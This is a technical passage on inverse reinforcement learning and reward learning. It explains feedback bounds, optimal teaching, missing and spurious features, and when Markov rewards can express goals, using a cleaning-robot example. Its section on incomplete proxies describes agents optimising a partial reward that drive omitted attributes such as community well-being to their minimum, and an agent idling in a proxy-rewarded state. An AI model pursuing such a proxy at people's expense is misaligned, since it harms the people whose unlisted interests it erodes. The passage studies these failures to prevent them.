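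Suppose the expert takes the long route across the robot's floor and the list starts with waiting. The difference in feature counts is (3, 0) − (10, 0) = (−7, 0), so the first weights are (−1, 0), which penalise only delay. The short route is optimal under these weights, so the algorithm adds it to the list. The weights that best separate the long route from both waiting and the short route are then proportional to (−1, −9). Under these weights the robot takes the long route, matching the expert exactly, so the algorithm stops.

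The owner's weights are (−1, −4), so the algorithm has learned the wrong weights, even though they produce the right behaviour here. They could lead to the wrong choice elsewhere. For example, the owner prefers a route over one white and one grey cell, which scores −5, to a route over seven white cells, which scores −7. An agent that kept the weights (−1, −9) would take the second route, because it would score the first at −10.

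Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after at most a constant times

(k/((1 − γ)²ε²))·log(k/((1 − γ)ε))

rounds. If nobody wants to rely on a random mixture of the policies it finds, a designer can inspect them and pick a good one. The designer never has to look at more than k + 1, because any mixture of points in k dimensions is also a mixture of at most k + 1 of them.

The expert's feature counts come from observation, so the learner also needs enough trajectories to estimate them. To come within ε of the expert's value with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

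m ≥ (2k/(ε(1 − γ))²)·ln(2k/δ)

trajectories. The factor k comes from measuring the error as a distance between two lists of k counts. Keeping this distance below ε can require each count to be accurate to ε/√k, and an average that is √k times more accurate takes k times as many observations.

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, remove this factor by looking at the largest error in any single count. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, an error of at most ε in every count changes the value by at most ε. The number of trajectories needed then grows only with ln k. They believe that the same analysis applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. If so, the improvement comes from the proof rather than the new method.

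The method reduces the number of rounds from order k ln k to order ln k. It treats learning as a game in which an opponent chooses the weights to make the apprentice perform as badly as possible relative to the expert. All features start with equal weight. In each round, the algorithm finds an optimal policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert. At the end, it picks one of these policies uniformly at random.

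This game requires the designer to know whether each feature is good or bad, and that knowledge can make the apprentice better than the expert. Suppose the expert crosses four white cells and one grey cell. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm tries to match the expert's counts. If the designer specifies that both kinds of cell are undesirable, the apprentice can instead take the long route, which has three white cells and no grey ones, and is better whatever the exact weights. A designer who doesn't know which features are good or bad can add a negative copy of each one. This roughly doubles k, which has little effect on a bound that depends on ln k.

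The small dependence on k also requires a limit on the sum of the weights. For a cleaning robot whose k rooms are each worth up to 1, the weights can add up to k. Dividing them by k brings the sum within the limit but also divides the allowed loss by k, which multiplies the number of trajectories needed by k².

### Learning from surprises and from rankings

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that acts for the same person across a series of different tasks. The person gives a demonstration only when the agent surprises them by acting suboptimally by their standards, and the agent tries to keep these surprises few. Because the tasks vary, the demonstrations can distinguish between weights that would fit a single task equally well.

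We can bound the number of surprises with the ellipsoid method, a standard technique from optimisation. The agent keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains the person's weights, and acts on the weights at its centre. Suppose a surprise means a loss of more than ε, and the demonstration reveals the person's feature counts. The demonstrated policy earns more reward than the agent's under the person's weights, but not under the weights at the centre. This gives an inequality that cuts the ellipsoid through its centre, and the agent fits a new ellipsoid around the half that contains the person's weights.

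Each cut multiplies the volume by less than e^(−1/(2(k+1))). The volume can't shrink forever, because weights very close to the person's pass every test too. If the person's weight vector has length at most 1 and feature counts never differ by more than B, a ball of radius ε/B around that vector always survives. Starting from a ball of radius 2, the agent therefore causes at most

2k(k + 1)·ln(2B/ε)

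surprises. The quadratic dependence on k comes from using ellipsoids. An agent that acted on the exact centre of gravity of the remaining weights would exclude at least 37 per cent of them by volume at each surprise, so the number would grow only in proportion to k. For ε/B = 0.1 and 64 features, the limit would fall from about 25,000 surprises to 418. But finding an exact centre of gravity takes far more computation in high dimensions.

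The table compares these results. For the two methods that match an expert, γ is 0.9, δ is 0.05 and the allowed loss is 1, a tenth of the highest possible value. The figures for Syed and Schapire assume that the limited number of trajectories is the only source of error.

| Result | k = 3 | k = 64 | k = 4,096 | What it secures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum yes/no answers, ε = 0.1 | 7 | 209 | 13,600 | Direction of the weights |
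| Surprises, ellipsoid method, ε/B = 0.1 | 72 | 25,000 | 100 million | Performance on the tasks |
| Trajectories, Abbeel and Ng | 2,900 | 100,000 | 9.8 million | Performance in one environment |
| Trajectories, Syed and Schapire | 8,600 | 14,100 | 21,600 | Performance in one environment |

The first row is a lower bound for any method. The other rows give numbers that are always enough, so an actual learner may need far fewer. Abbeel and Ng's bound is the lower of the two trajectory bounds for small k, and the two cross at nine features.

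A learner that needs only a ranking can also use the features to ask fewer questions. Jamieson and Nowak's *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) starts from the same counting argument, in which each comparison gives one bit. Sorting ten trajectories that could be in any order takes at least 22 comparisons, because there are 3,628,800 possible orders. Jamieson and Nowak assume that the objects are points in a d-dimensional space and that the ranking is consistent with distances in that space.

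A person who ranks objects by how close they are to an ideal point r is also ranking them by a linear reward. The negative squared distance of an object x from r is −|x|² + 2r·x − |r|². The last term is the same for every object, so the ranking depends only on a linear function of d + 1 features, namely the d coordinates of x and |x|². Cover's numbers therefore apply. With three features, ten trajectories have at most 1,742 rankings, which lowers the minimum number of comparisons from 22 to 11, or to seven with two features. As the number of trajectories N grows, the minimum with k features grows like 2(k − 1)·log₂N instead of N·log₂N.

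To get near this minimum, the learner should skip every pair whose order already follows from earlier answers. It can use linear programming to identify these pairs. Once the ranking is complete, the answers determine the region of weights that produces it, but not where in that region the person's weights lie.

### Teaching with chosen demonstrations

A teacher who knows the weights can choose demonstrations that rule out as many other weights as possible. The smallest set of demonstrations that works is a useful benchmark for learners that choose their own questions. Brown and Niekum compare two ways to find such a set.

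Volume minimisation, Cakmak and Lopes's method, draws random weight vectors from a cube and counts how many satisfy the inequalities from the demonstrations so far. It then adds the demonstration that lowers this count most. In Brown and Niekum's experiments, it stops when no demonstration lowers the count further.

Brown and Niekum's own method, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, works out the inequalities that define the consistent reward set of the teacher's policy, without estimating volumes, and deletes the redundant ones. For each possible demonstration, it lists which of the remaining inequalities that demonstration would teach. It then repeatedly picks the demonstration that adds the most new inequalities until it has covered them all. On the six-cell grid, a single demonstration from the top right cell is enough, because its path passes through both cells that supply the remaining inequalities.

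Both methods were tested on 20 random 9 by 9 grids with eight features. Each demonstration consisted of a single state and the teacher's action in that state.

| Method | Pairs shown | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10,000 samples | 3.9 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 |
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 1 million samples | 6.7 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
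| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1.0 |
| Set cover, redundant rows kept | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
| Random pairs | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0.0 |

Volume minimisation uses fewer pairs because it stops too early. Random pairs led to a much lower loss because there were about twice as many. Set cover used about as many pairs as random choice and cut the share of wrong actions from 10.1 to 0.7 per cent, so most of its advantage over random choice is in states where a wrong action loses little reward.

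Some of the early stopping comes from the flat regions that ties create. To avoid ties, Brown and Niekum also ran a test with a deterministic teacher on 6 by 6 grids. As the number of features grew, set cover chose more demonstrations, as it should. The number chosen by volume minimisation levelled off and fell slightly, and was consistently too low from about ten features on.

The floor calculation explains why. If the random samples are spread evenly over all directions, the share within 0.1 radians of the true weights is at most one in ten million for eight features and one in a billion for ten. With the million samples that Brown and Niekum used in this test, the algorithm would probably have none left in such a small region. The count is then zero, so no demonstration can lower it, and the algorithm stops even though many different weights still fit. Using ten times as many samples allows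 only 3.3 more halvings of the region. Exact calculation isn't practical either, because computing volumes exactly is intractable in high dimensions.

The standard guarantee for the set-cover method is that it covers all n inequalities with at most 1 + ln n times as many demonstrations as necessary, or up to 5.6 times as many when n is 100. This is weaker than Brown and Niekum suggest when they call the method a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest teaching set. Their figure applies when the number of demonstrations is fixed, and it means that the method covers at least 63 per cent as many inequalities as the best choice of demonstrations would.

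Brown and Niekum used the teacher's set cover benchmark to judge how well learners choose their own questions. On 100 random grids with ten features, the learners asked for demonstrations from states of their choice. Those that asked where they were most uncertain about the best action ended up doing no better than those that asked at random. Those that asked where they risked the largest loss came close to the benchmark, although they didn't know the weights.

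A learner can also need fewer demonstrations if it takes into account that they were chosen to teach it. Brown and Niekum's learning algorithm favours rewards under which the demonstrations would be optimal and informative. If a teacher shows only a short path, the algorithm assigns a lower probability to any reward under which a longer path would have been more informative. In a simulated task of sorting balls into four bins, it learned from fewer demonstrations than a standard method.

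The best demonstrations depend on the learner too. In the five-state example from Lopes and Melo, the teacher shows most learners the move from state 1 to state 2, on the way to the higher reward in state 5. But for a learner whose attempts at that move succeed only one time in twenty, heading for state 2 is worth about 5.6, while going to state 3 is worth 9. That learner needs to see the move to state 3 instead, so no single lesson can teach both kinds of learner.

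*Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a learner that avoids going near certain cells. The teacher demonstrates collecting stars, worth 1.0 each, but the learner can't do the same without going near those cells. It imitates the teacher as closely as it can and ends up with a poor policy. It would have learned a better one from a demonstration of collecting the other objects, worth 0.9 each.

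### Which kind of feedback narrows the weights fastest

Larian and colleagues compare four kinds of feedback by the inequalities each one gives:

- A demonstration shows that the person's action is at least as good as every alternative in each state along the way.
- A comparison shows which of two trajectories is better, and they may start in different places.
- A correction improves on a trajectory of the agent's from the same starting state.
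- An emergency stop shows that staying put from that moment would be better than carrying on.

One experiment on a small grid with two features measured the share of possible weights left after up to 20 random pieces of each kind of feedback. Demonstrations left the smallest share at every budget, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. A single demonstration left only a narrow wedge of possible weights. Comparisons came close to demonstrations after about 15 queries, while corrections and emergency stops levelled off with much wider regions left.

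With unlimited feedback the order changes, and comparisons leave the smallest region because they also rank bad trajectories against each other. Emergency stops are the most limited because each one involves only the features that occur along a single trajectory. Larian and colleagues say comparisons overtake demonstrations as the budget grows, but the curves they measured don't cross within 20 queries, so the evidence for the advantage of comparisons is the proof for unlimited data.

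The result for small budgets depends partly on what counts as one query. A demonstration with four steps and four possible actions at each step can carry eight bits, while a comparison carries one. Driving a robot along a route also takes a person more effort than choosing between two videos. The ranking of feedback types could therefore change if the budget were measured in minutes of the person's time.

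### When more feedback from one environment doesn't help

The lower bound assumes that the learner can ask about any trade-off, but a single environment offers only some of them. On the robot's first floor with the wet feature, no answer distinguishes weights that differ only along (1, 9, 7), so the learner can't reach ε = 0.1 however many questions it asks.

The weights can remain ambiguous even when the feature counts vary in every direction. With the three original routes and only the white and grey features, the owner can make three comparisons. Together they leave a wedge of 20.2 degrees, almost twice the width that ε = 0.1 allows, and repeating them doesn't narrow it. The five questions at the start of this section did better because they included trade-offs that don't arise between these routes, such as one grey cell against 5.03 white ones.

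Larian and colleagues checked how common such differences are in 200 random six-cell grids. Some layouts confined the weights to a thin wedge, while others, typically those with more grey cells, left a much larger region.

Their teaching algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching, extends Brown and Niekum's method to several environments. It takes four steps:

1. List every distinct inequality that feedback could give in any of the training environments.
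2. Repeatedly choose the environment that adds the most inequalities not yet covered, until the chosen environments cover the whole list.
3. Within those environments, choose pieces of feedback in the same way.
4. Let the learner infer weights from this feedback with Abbeel and Ng's method.

The list leaves out duplicates but, as defined, keeps inequalities that others imply. In Brown and Niekum's experiment, keeping these redundant inequalities raised the number of pairs from 17 to 67.

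Larian and colleagues generated 50 environments in each of two domains and kept ten of them out of the teaching. The first domain was a set of 6 by 6 grids. The second was a set of grids with lava and had four features: distance to the goal, being on lava, being next to lava and a small penalty per step. They repeated each experiment ten times. For comparison, they also spread the same number of queries evenly over the environments.

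On the unseen 6 by 6 grids, the learned rewards led to zero regret with all four kinds of feedback, so the agent lost nothing compared with optimal behaviour. On the unseen lava grids, regret was near zero. An even spread did worse in both domains. In a separate map of all 50 lava layouts, average regret was 0.188 for emergency stops and zero for the other three kinds. Emergency stops also required the most environments there, 12 on average, against 5.5 for demonstrations.

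With queries spread evenly, emergency stops did better than comparisons on the lava grids, whereas comparisons did better on the small grid. Lava is the largest term in the reward, and people would press the button just before the agent entered it, but two random trajectories rarely differ in whether they touch lava. How informative an answer is therefore depends on who picks the question as well as on the kind of feedback.

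In all these experiments, a teacher who knew the true weights chose the feedback and never made a mistake, and every action had a predictable result. The unseen environments came from the same generator as the training ones. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback and continuous domains to future work. Their lava experiments used only four features and so don't show how the number of environments grows with k.

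## What goes wrong when there are too few features?

An agent that lacks a feature can behave perfectly in one environment and badly in another, and sometimes no weights on the features it does have can prevent this. Suppose the robot's owner now has weights (−1, −4, −3) on white, grey and wet cells. The robot has no moisture sensor, so its reward can depend only on white and grey cells, and its weights on them are (−1, −1). One cell of the long route is wet on only some days.

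| Route | White, grey, wet | Value to the owner | Value to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | (1, 1, 0) | −5 | −2 |
| Long, on a wet day | (3, 0, 1) | −6 | −3 |
| Long, on a dry day | (3, 0, 0) | −3 | −3 |
| Wait | (10, 0, 0) | −10 | −10 |

On a wet day, the short route is best for both the owner and the robot. On a dry day, the owner prefers the long route but the robot still takes the short one, which lowers the owner's reward by 2.

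A tester who examines the robot only on a wet day can't discover this. The constraint matrix Δ then has the rows (−2, 1, −1) and (−9, 1, 0), and the robot's weights, written as (−1, −1, 0), score 1 and 8 on them. Both scores are positive, so the robot passes, and it is aligned on wet days. The dry day adds the row (2, −1, 0), on which the weights score −1, so the robot fails.

Changing the robot's weights doesn't solve the problem. The long route has the same white and grey counts on both days, so any reward based on those counts ranks the routes the same way on both. With the owner's weights for white and grey, (−1, −4), the robot takes the long route every day and loses 1 whenever it is wet. A more flexible function of the same two counts wouldn't help. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that the choice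 of features limits the rewards a robot can learn, whether it combines the features with a weighted sum or a neural network.

If a fraction p of days are wet, the long route is worth −3 − 3p to the owner on average. The robot should always take the long route if p is below 2/3 and always the short one if p is above 2/3. It then loses at most 2/3 per day on average compared with a robot that can sense water. But the missing feature can also distort the weights of the features the robot does have. A robot that learns only from wet days will conclude that a grey cell is less than twice as bad as a white one, when it is actually four times as bad.

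### Teaching risk

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how much of what a teacher cares about is hidden from a learner. The teacher's reward is w·φ(s), with w scaled to length 1. The learner sees only Aφ(s), where A is a matrix that might, for example, drop some of the features. A direction v is hidden if Av = 0. The teaching risk is

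ρ(A; w) = the maximum of w·v over all hidden v of length at most 1.

The maximum occurs when v points along the hidden part of w, so ρ is the length of that part. ρ is 0 if nothing hidden matters to the teacher and 1 if everything that matters is hidden. For the robot, the hidden directions are the multiples of (0, 0, 1). The owner's weight vector has length √(1 + 16 + 9) = 5.10, so the teaching risk is 3/5.10 = 0.59.

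To see how this limits the loss, let d be the difference between the teacher's feature counts and the learner's. Split d into a hidden part h and a part u at right angles to all hidden directions. Then

|w·d| ≤ |w·u| + |w·h| ≤ ‖u‖ + ρ‖h‖.

If the learner matches the teacher's counts exactly in the features it sees, u is zero and the loss is at most ρ‖h‖. If the learner matches them only to within ε, then ‖u‖ is less than ε/σ, where σ is the smallest factor by which A multiplies the length of a vector perpendicular to the hidden directions. The loss is therefore less than ε/σ + ρD, where D is the largest distance between the feature counts of any two policies.

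Suppose a floor has both a wet and a dry version of the long route, and the owner demonstrates the dry one. The robot can't tell them apart and may take the wet one. The two routes' counts differ by a hidden vector of length 1, so the loss is at most 0.59, or 0.59 × 5.10 = 3 in the owner's units, which is exactly the difference between −3 and −6.

The robot lost 2 on a dry day because it applied weights from a wet day. The teaching risk doesn't account for this loss, because the dry long route and the short one differ only in features that the robot can see. If the owner had demonstrated the long route on a dry day, the robot could have matched the route's feature counts exactly and lost nothing. The bound covers imitation within one environment, not rewards that an agent reuses in another.

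The general bound can also be very loose. On a wet day, the two routes farthest apart are the short one and waiting, at a distance of 9.06. With a perfect match in the visible features, the bound allows a loss of 3 × 9.06, or about 27, but even the worst route loses only 5. In experiments on 20 by 20 grids with 100 features, Haug and colleagues gave learners random views with 1 to 100 dimensions. Performance varied less when the teaching risk was low, but was often good even when the risk was high.

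Another weakness of the teaching risk is that it accounts for a feature's weight but not for how much the feature's count can vary. The next table is for a wet day, and each agent in it lacks one feature and uses the owner's weights for the other two.

| Missing feature | Teaching risk | Agent's route | Owner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.20 | Wait | 5 |
| Wet | 0.59 | Long | 1 |
| Grey | 0.78 | Short | 0 |

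Hiding the feature with the lowest teaching risk leads to the largest loss, because the robot can enter ten white cells but at most one grey or wet one. This doesn't contradict the bound, since these agents don't imitate the owner, but it shows that teaching risk alone is a poor guide to which feature matters most. Teaching risk also depends on the units. If the designer counts white cells in tens, their weight becomes −10 and the risk from hiding them rises from 0.20 to 0.89, although the reward is the same.

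When features are missing, the best behaviour may not be the best demonstration. Haug and colleagues give an example with five cells in a row, with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 before scaling. The learner can recognise only the middle cell. An optimal teacher goes right and alternates between the last two cells, averaging 0.75 per step in the long run. To the learner, alternating between the first two cells looks the same, but that averages −0.75. If the teacher instead alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the worst behaviour that looks the same to the learner averages −0.25.

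They also prove that whenever the teaching risk is above zero, the teacher's optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can represent. The proof assumes that the set of reachable feature counts has a smooth boundary. In a finite environment with several features, this set has corners, so the result may not hold. It fails for the robot, whose teaching risk is 0.59, because the owner's best route on a wet day is also the best under the robot's weights of (−1, −1).

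### When optimising an incomplete reward makes things worse

The robot can't do unlimited damage, because it has only a few routes to choose from. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when leaving something out of a reward can make a person arbitrarily worse off. In its model, the state of the world lists the amounts of L attributes, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so the person can't have more of everything. The model represents this limit with a function C, which also rises with each attribute and must stay at or below zero. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot's reward, called the proxy, depends on fewer than L attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy.

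If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest value. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which this must end badly for every continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes. Two assumptions do most of the work:

- For every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, which here means a closed set of limited size. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction makes the state either infeasible or worse than u.
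- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. How low depends on u.

The person's utility then eventually falls to u or below, however the robot optimises. The compactness condition is also necessary. Without it, the robot can fully optimise some incomplete proxy while the person's utility keeps returning to some fixed level or higher.

A linear utility with a linear resource limit never meets the compactness condition if there are two or more attributes. One can always trade one attribute for another at a rate that keeps resource use constant. Utility then changes at a constant rate, so in one of the two directions it never falls, however far the trade goes. Some incomplete proxies are still disastrous. If utility is s₁ + 2s₂ and s₁ + s₂ can't exceed 10, a robot that maximises s₁ lowers the person's utility by 1 for every unit it shifts from s₂ to s₁, but a robot that maximises s₂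 raises it by 1 for every unit it shifts the other way. For a linear reward, the theorem therefore needs a curved resource limit, under which each extra unit of an attribute eventually uses more resources than the last.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, then raises revenue and engagement together while diversity and well-being fall.

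| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy and utility rise together at first, so the proxy would seem to work. The loss stops growing at 14.1 because the resource limit applies to the squares of the attributes, which means pushing diversity below zero would use up resources again. The loss can be unlimited only if the robot can keep freeing up resources by reducing some attribute.

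One remedy is to make the robot leave all omitted attributes unchanged. Any increase in a suitable proxy then benefits the person. But the robot has to avoid changing many attributes that nobody has listed for it.

The other remedy is for the person to update the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot could destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute before the first update. The safest response is then to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot never wastes resources. Under this assumption, the person includes in the proxy the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources. In the recommendation example, an attribute at level s has sensitivity 1/(2s), so revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 0.5, and diversity and well-being with 0.07. The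 original proxy is the right one until all four attributes reach level 5, when the person should stop the system. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state if utility is concave and the resource function is convex. Roughly, this means each extra unit of an attribute adds no more utility than the last and uses at least as many resources. At each update, the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others fixed. However, the person has to know how sensitive each attribute is. Designers won't notice community well-being falling if they can't measure it or haven't thought of it.

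A reward can also fail badly when no feature is missing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that gets a large reward M for reaching its real goal, but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives a small reward to a state that is only useful for reaching the goal, the agent can average M/20 per step by staying there, which is more than it would get by pursuing the goal. The designer needs to correct a weight, and adding features wouldn't help.

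### When only the zero reward fits

A missing feature can also make a person's choices look contradictory. Suppose another floor offers the short route and a dry route over four white cells. The owner values these at −5 and −4 and takes the dry route. On a wet day on the first floor, the owner took the short route instead of the long one. To a learner that can't see water, the owner crosses a grey cell to save two white cells but refuses to cross one to save three. The learner's inequalities are

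- short over long: −2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0
- short over waiting: −9w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0
- four white cells over short: 3w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0

Adding the first and third gives w₁ ≥ 0, while adding the second and third gives −6w₁ ≥ 0. So w₁ must be zero, which forces w₂ to be zero too, and only the zero reward fits the owner's behaviour.

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies this in linear MDPs, which are Markov decision processes whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in features of state-action pairs. Q-values are then also linear in the features, so at each time step a single weight vector must give the expert's action the highest Q-value in every state. One example has two states, two actions and a single feature, and the expert takes the first action in both states. In the first state, the feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second.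 In the second state, these values are swapped. The expert's action is optimal in the first state only if the weight is at least zero, and in the second only if it is at most zero, so only the zero reward fits.

Their Proposition 3.1 puts the features of all the expert's actions into one set and those of all rejected actions into another. According to the proposition, only the zero reward fits if no hyperplane separates the two sets at any time step. This claim is too strong. Suppose the expert chooses a feature value of 1/3 rather than 0 in one state, and 1 rather than 2/3 in another. No threshold separates 1/3 and 1 from 0 and 2/3, yet every positive weight fits both choices.

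The correct condition, like the constraint matrix Δ, uses differences between the chosen action and each rejected one in the same state. Some nonzero weights fit the choices if and only if there is a hyperplane through the origin with all these differences on one side of it or on the hyperplane itself. With k features, such a hyperplane always exists for k or fewer differences, so ruling out all nonzero weights takes at least k + 1. The robot had two visible features, and it took three inequalities to produce a contradiction. With 64 features it would take at least 65, so when a learner has more features, it can take more comparisons to reveal that an important one is missing.

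A single choice by the expert can also greatly change which rewards fit exactly. Lazzati and colleagues consider an expert who chooses between two actions in each of S states, with a single feature that is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. Every non-negative weight fits if the expert always takes the first action, but only a weight of zero fits if the expert takes the second action in just one state. A learner that doesn't know the policy must therefore check all S states to find the exact set of rewards that fit, even though there is only one weight.

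They propose measuring how well a reward fits by how much the expert's policy loses under it. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) develops the same idea and calculates the loss for this example. If the weight is θ > 0 and all states are equally likely, an expert who deviates in one state loses θ/S on average. With 1,000 states and a weight of 1, the loss is 0.001, so the reward still explains the expert's behaviour almost perfectly. However, the rewards must be on a common scale. The number of samples their algorithm needs in linear MDPs doesn't depend on the number of states.

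This measure makes learning less fragile, but we can't tell from it why the fit is imperfect. Under the weights (−1, −2.5), the owner's choices on the two floors each lose 0.5, which could be due to a missing feature or an occasional mistake by the owner.

### Goals that no state reward can express

With a moisture feature, a linear reward could express everything the robot's owner wants. For some goals, no state feature would make this possible. Suppose the owner wants the robot to keep to the same side, left or right, in two successive corridors, and doesn't mind which. Let the rewards for left and right be a₁ and a₂ in the first corridor and b₁ and b₂ in the second, with any discount included. The two acceptable plans are worth a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂, and the two unacceptable ones are worth a₁ + b₂ and a₂ + b₁. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable plans can't both be worth more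 than the unacceptable ones.

This example is adapted from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which studies Markov rewards. These depend on the current state, the action and possibly the next state, but not on earlier history. In another of the paper's examples, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, and no Markov reward makes the four policies that do this better than all others. Giving every state-action pair its own feature doesn't help, because the linear form can then express every reward on those pairs, and none of them works. Adding memory to the state does help, such as a record of which side the robot took in the first corridor.

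A second kind of counterexample matters less in practice. In it, one policy is supposed to be better than another that differs only in a state the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that no Markov reward can give the two policies different values.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common inexpressible tasks are by generating small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, rewards could not express some of these sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies needn't resemble what people want, so the experiment doesn't show how often real goals have this problem. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) instead examines three classes of task chosen for their interest: tasks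 with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

Even if each environment has a reward that works for it, there may be no single reward that works for all of them. Abel and colleagues prove this for environments that share the same states and actions. The robot without a moisture sensor has a similar problem, but adding one feature solves it.

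### Finding out what is missing

In a finite environment, linear programming can distinguish these cases. Abel and colleagues use it to find a reward for a given task in polynomial time, or to establish that none exists. They require each acceptable policy to beat every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action and isn't itself acceptable. Their unknowns are the rewards, but a designer can restrict these to linear combinations of the features and proceed in three steps:

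1. Look for weights on the current features. If some satisfy all the inequalities, the features are sufficient for this task.
2. If none do, give every state-action pair its own reward and try again. If this works, at least one feature is missing.
3. If it still fails, no reward on these states and actions can express the task, and the state needs more information, such as a memory of past actions.

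This procedure requires a reliable list of acceptable policies. If the designer has only a person's choices, that person's mistakes can look like a missing feature. The procedure also doesn't show which feature is missing.

Haug and colleagues assume that a teacher knows the true weights and what the learner can see. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the feature that lowers the teaching risk most, and the learner imitates the teacher again after each addition. On 10 by 10 grids with 25 features and a few large rewards and obstacles, it usually started with one of those rewards or obstacles. They also ran 100 experiments on 20 by 20 grids with 100 features, where the teacher could choose from 70 randomly generated features to teach. The algorithm did much better than choosing at random. It did slightly worse than simulating the learner with each candidate feature, but that method took far longer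 and required knowing how the learner learns.

Bobu and colleagues let a person teach a robot a feature that nobody has programmed. In their main example, a robot arm carries a cup, and the person wants it kept away from a laptop. A single demonstration could also suggest that the person wants the cup upright or likes curved paths. So the person teaches the feature separately with feature traces. They place the arm directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and move it steadily away until they are comfortable with the distance. The robot learns a function whose value falls along each trace.

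The person doesn't have to assign numbers, which people do unreliably. A trace of n states implies n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 190 for 20 states. The 19 comparisons between neighbouring states imply the rest, but the trace still carries up to log₂(20!) ≈ 61 bits. To teach the cleaning robot about water, its owner could lead it from a puddle across damp floor to a dry patch.

The method has two versions. In one, the robot starts with some features and learns from the person's corrections. When it detects that its features are incomplete, it asks for traces, adds the new feature and updates its reward. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced this approach. Its central idea is that the robot should ask directly about missing features instead of inferring them from good behaviour. In the other version, the person first teaches every feature and then demonstrates the task.

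Bobu and colleagues compared both versions with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the reward directly from the raw state. A physical robot arm with seven joints learned features close to the true ones. When some features were already known, adding the missing one led to a reward that generalised better than the network's. When the robot had to learn every feature, it usually did better than the network, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features. Because of the pandemic, the novice study was run online with a simulated arm, which made the traces less accurate.

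Feature traces work only if the person knows what is missing and can show it getting steadily weaker. This is easy for distance from a laptop but harder for something like slowing down near objects. The person also has to confirm that the new feature is the right one, because a wrong feature can remove a contradiction too. Only zero weights fitted the owner's choices on the two floors. A moisture feature would explain those choices, but so would a feature that marks the long route on the first floor. With the route feature, the robot would keep avoiding the long route on dry days.

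## What goes wrong when there are too many features?

Extra features give a learner more ways to explain the same behaviour, and some of those explanations fail in a new environment. Suppose the robot's designer adds a feature that equals 1 on shaded cells. The owner doesn't care about shade, so the owner's weights on white, grey and shaded cells are (−1, −4, 0). But on the training floors, every grey cell is in the shade and every white cell is in the sun. Shade therefore duplicates grey there, as the redundant "dark" feature did, and the learner can infer at most that the grey and shade weights add up to −4 from the owner's choices.

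In the afternoon, the grey cell on the short route is now in the sun, and one white cell on the long route is in the shade. The short route's counts change from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 0), and the long route's from (3, 0, 0) to (3, 0, 1).

| Learned weights | Short and long, in training | Short and long, in the afternoon | Afternoon choice | Owner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −4, 0) | −5, −3 | −5, −3 | Long | 0 |
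| (−1, −2, −2) | −5, −3 | −3, −5 | Short | 2 |
| (−1, 0, −4) | −5, −3 | −1, −7 | Short | 2 |
| (−1, −10, 6) | −5, −3 | −11, 3 | Long | 0 |

Moving an amount t of the weight from grey to shade doesn't change the training values, but it changes the afternoon values to −5 + t and −3 − t, so the robot takes the wrong route once t exceeds 1. Gradient descent starting with both weights at zero ends up with the even split, because two features that are always equal in training get equal adjustments. The weights in the last row happen to work for these two routes, but they give a reward of 5 for each shaded white cell. If the robot could stop in the shade, it would stay there until time ran out, and the owner would lose 7.

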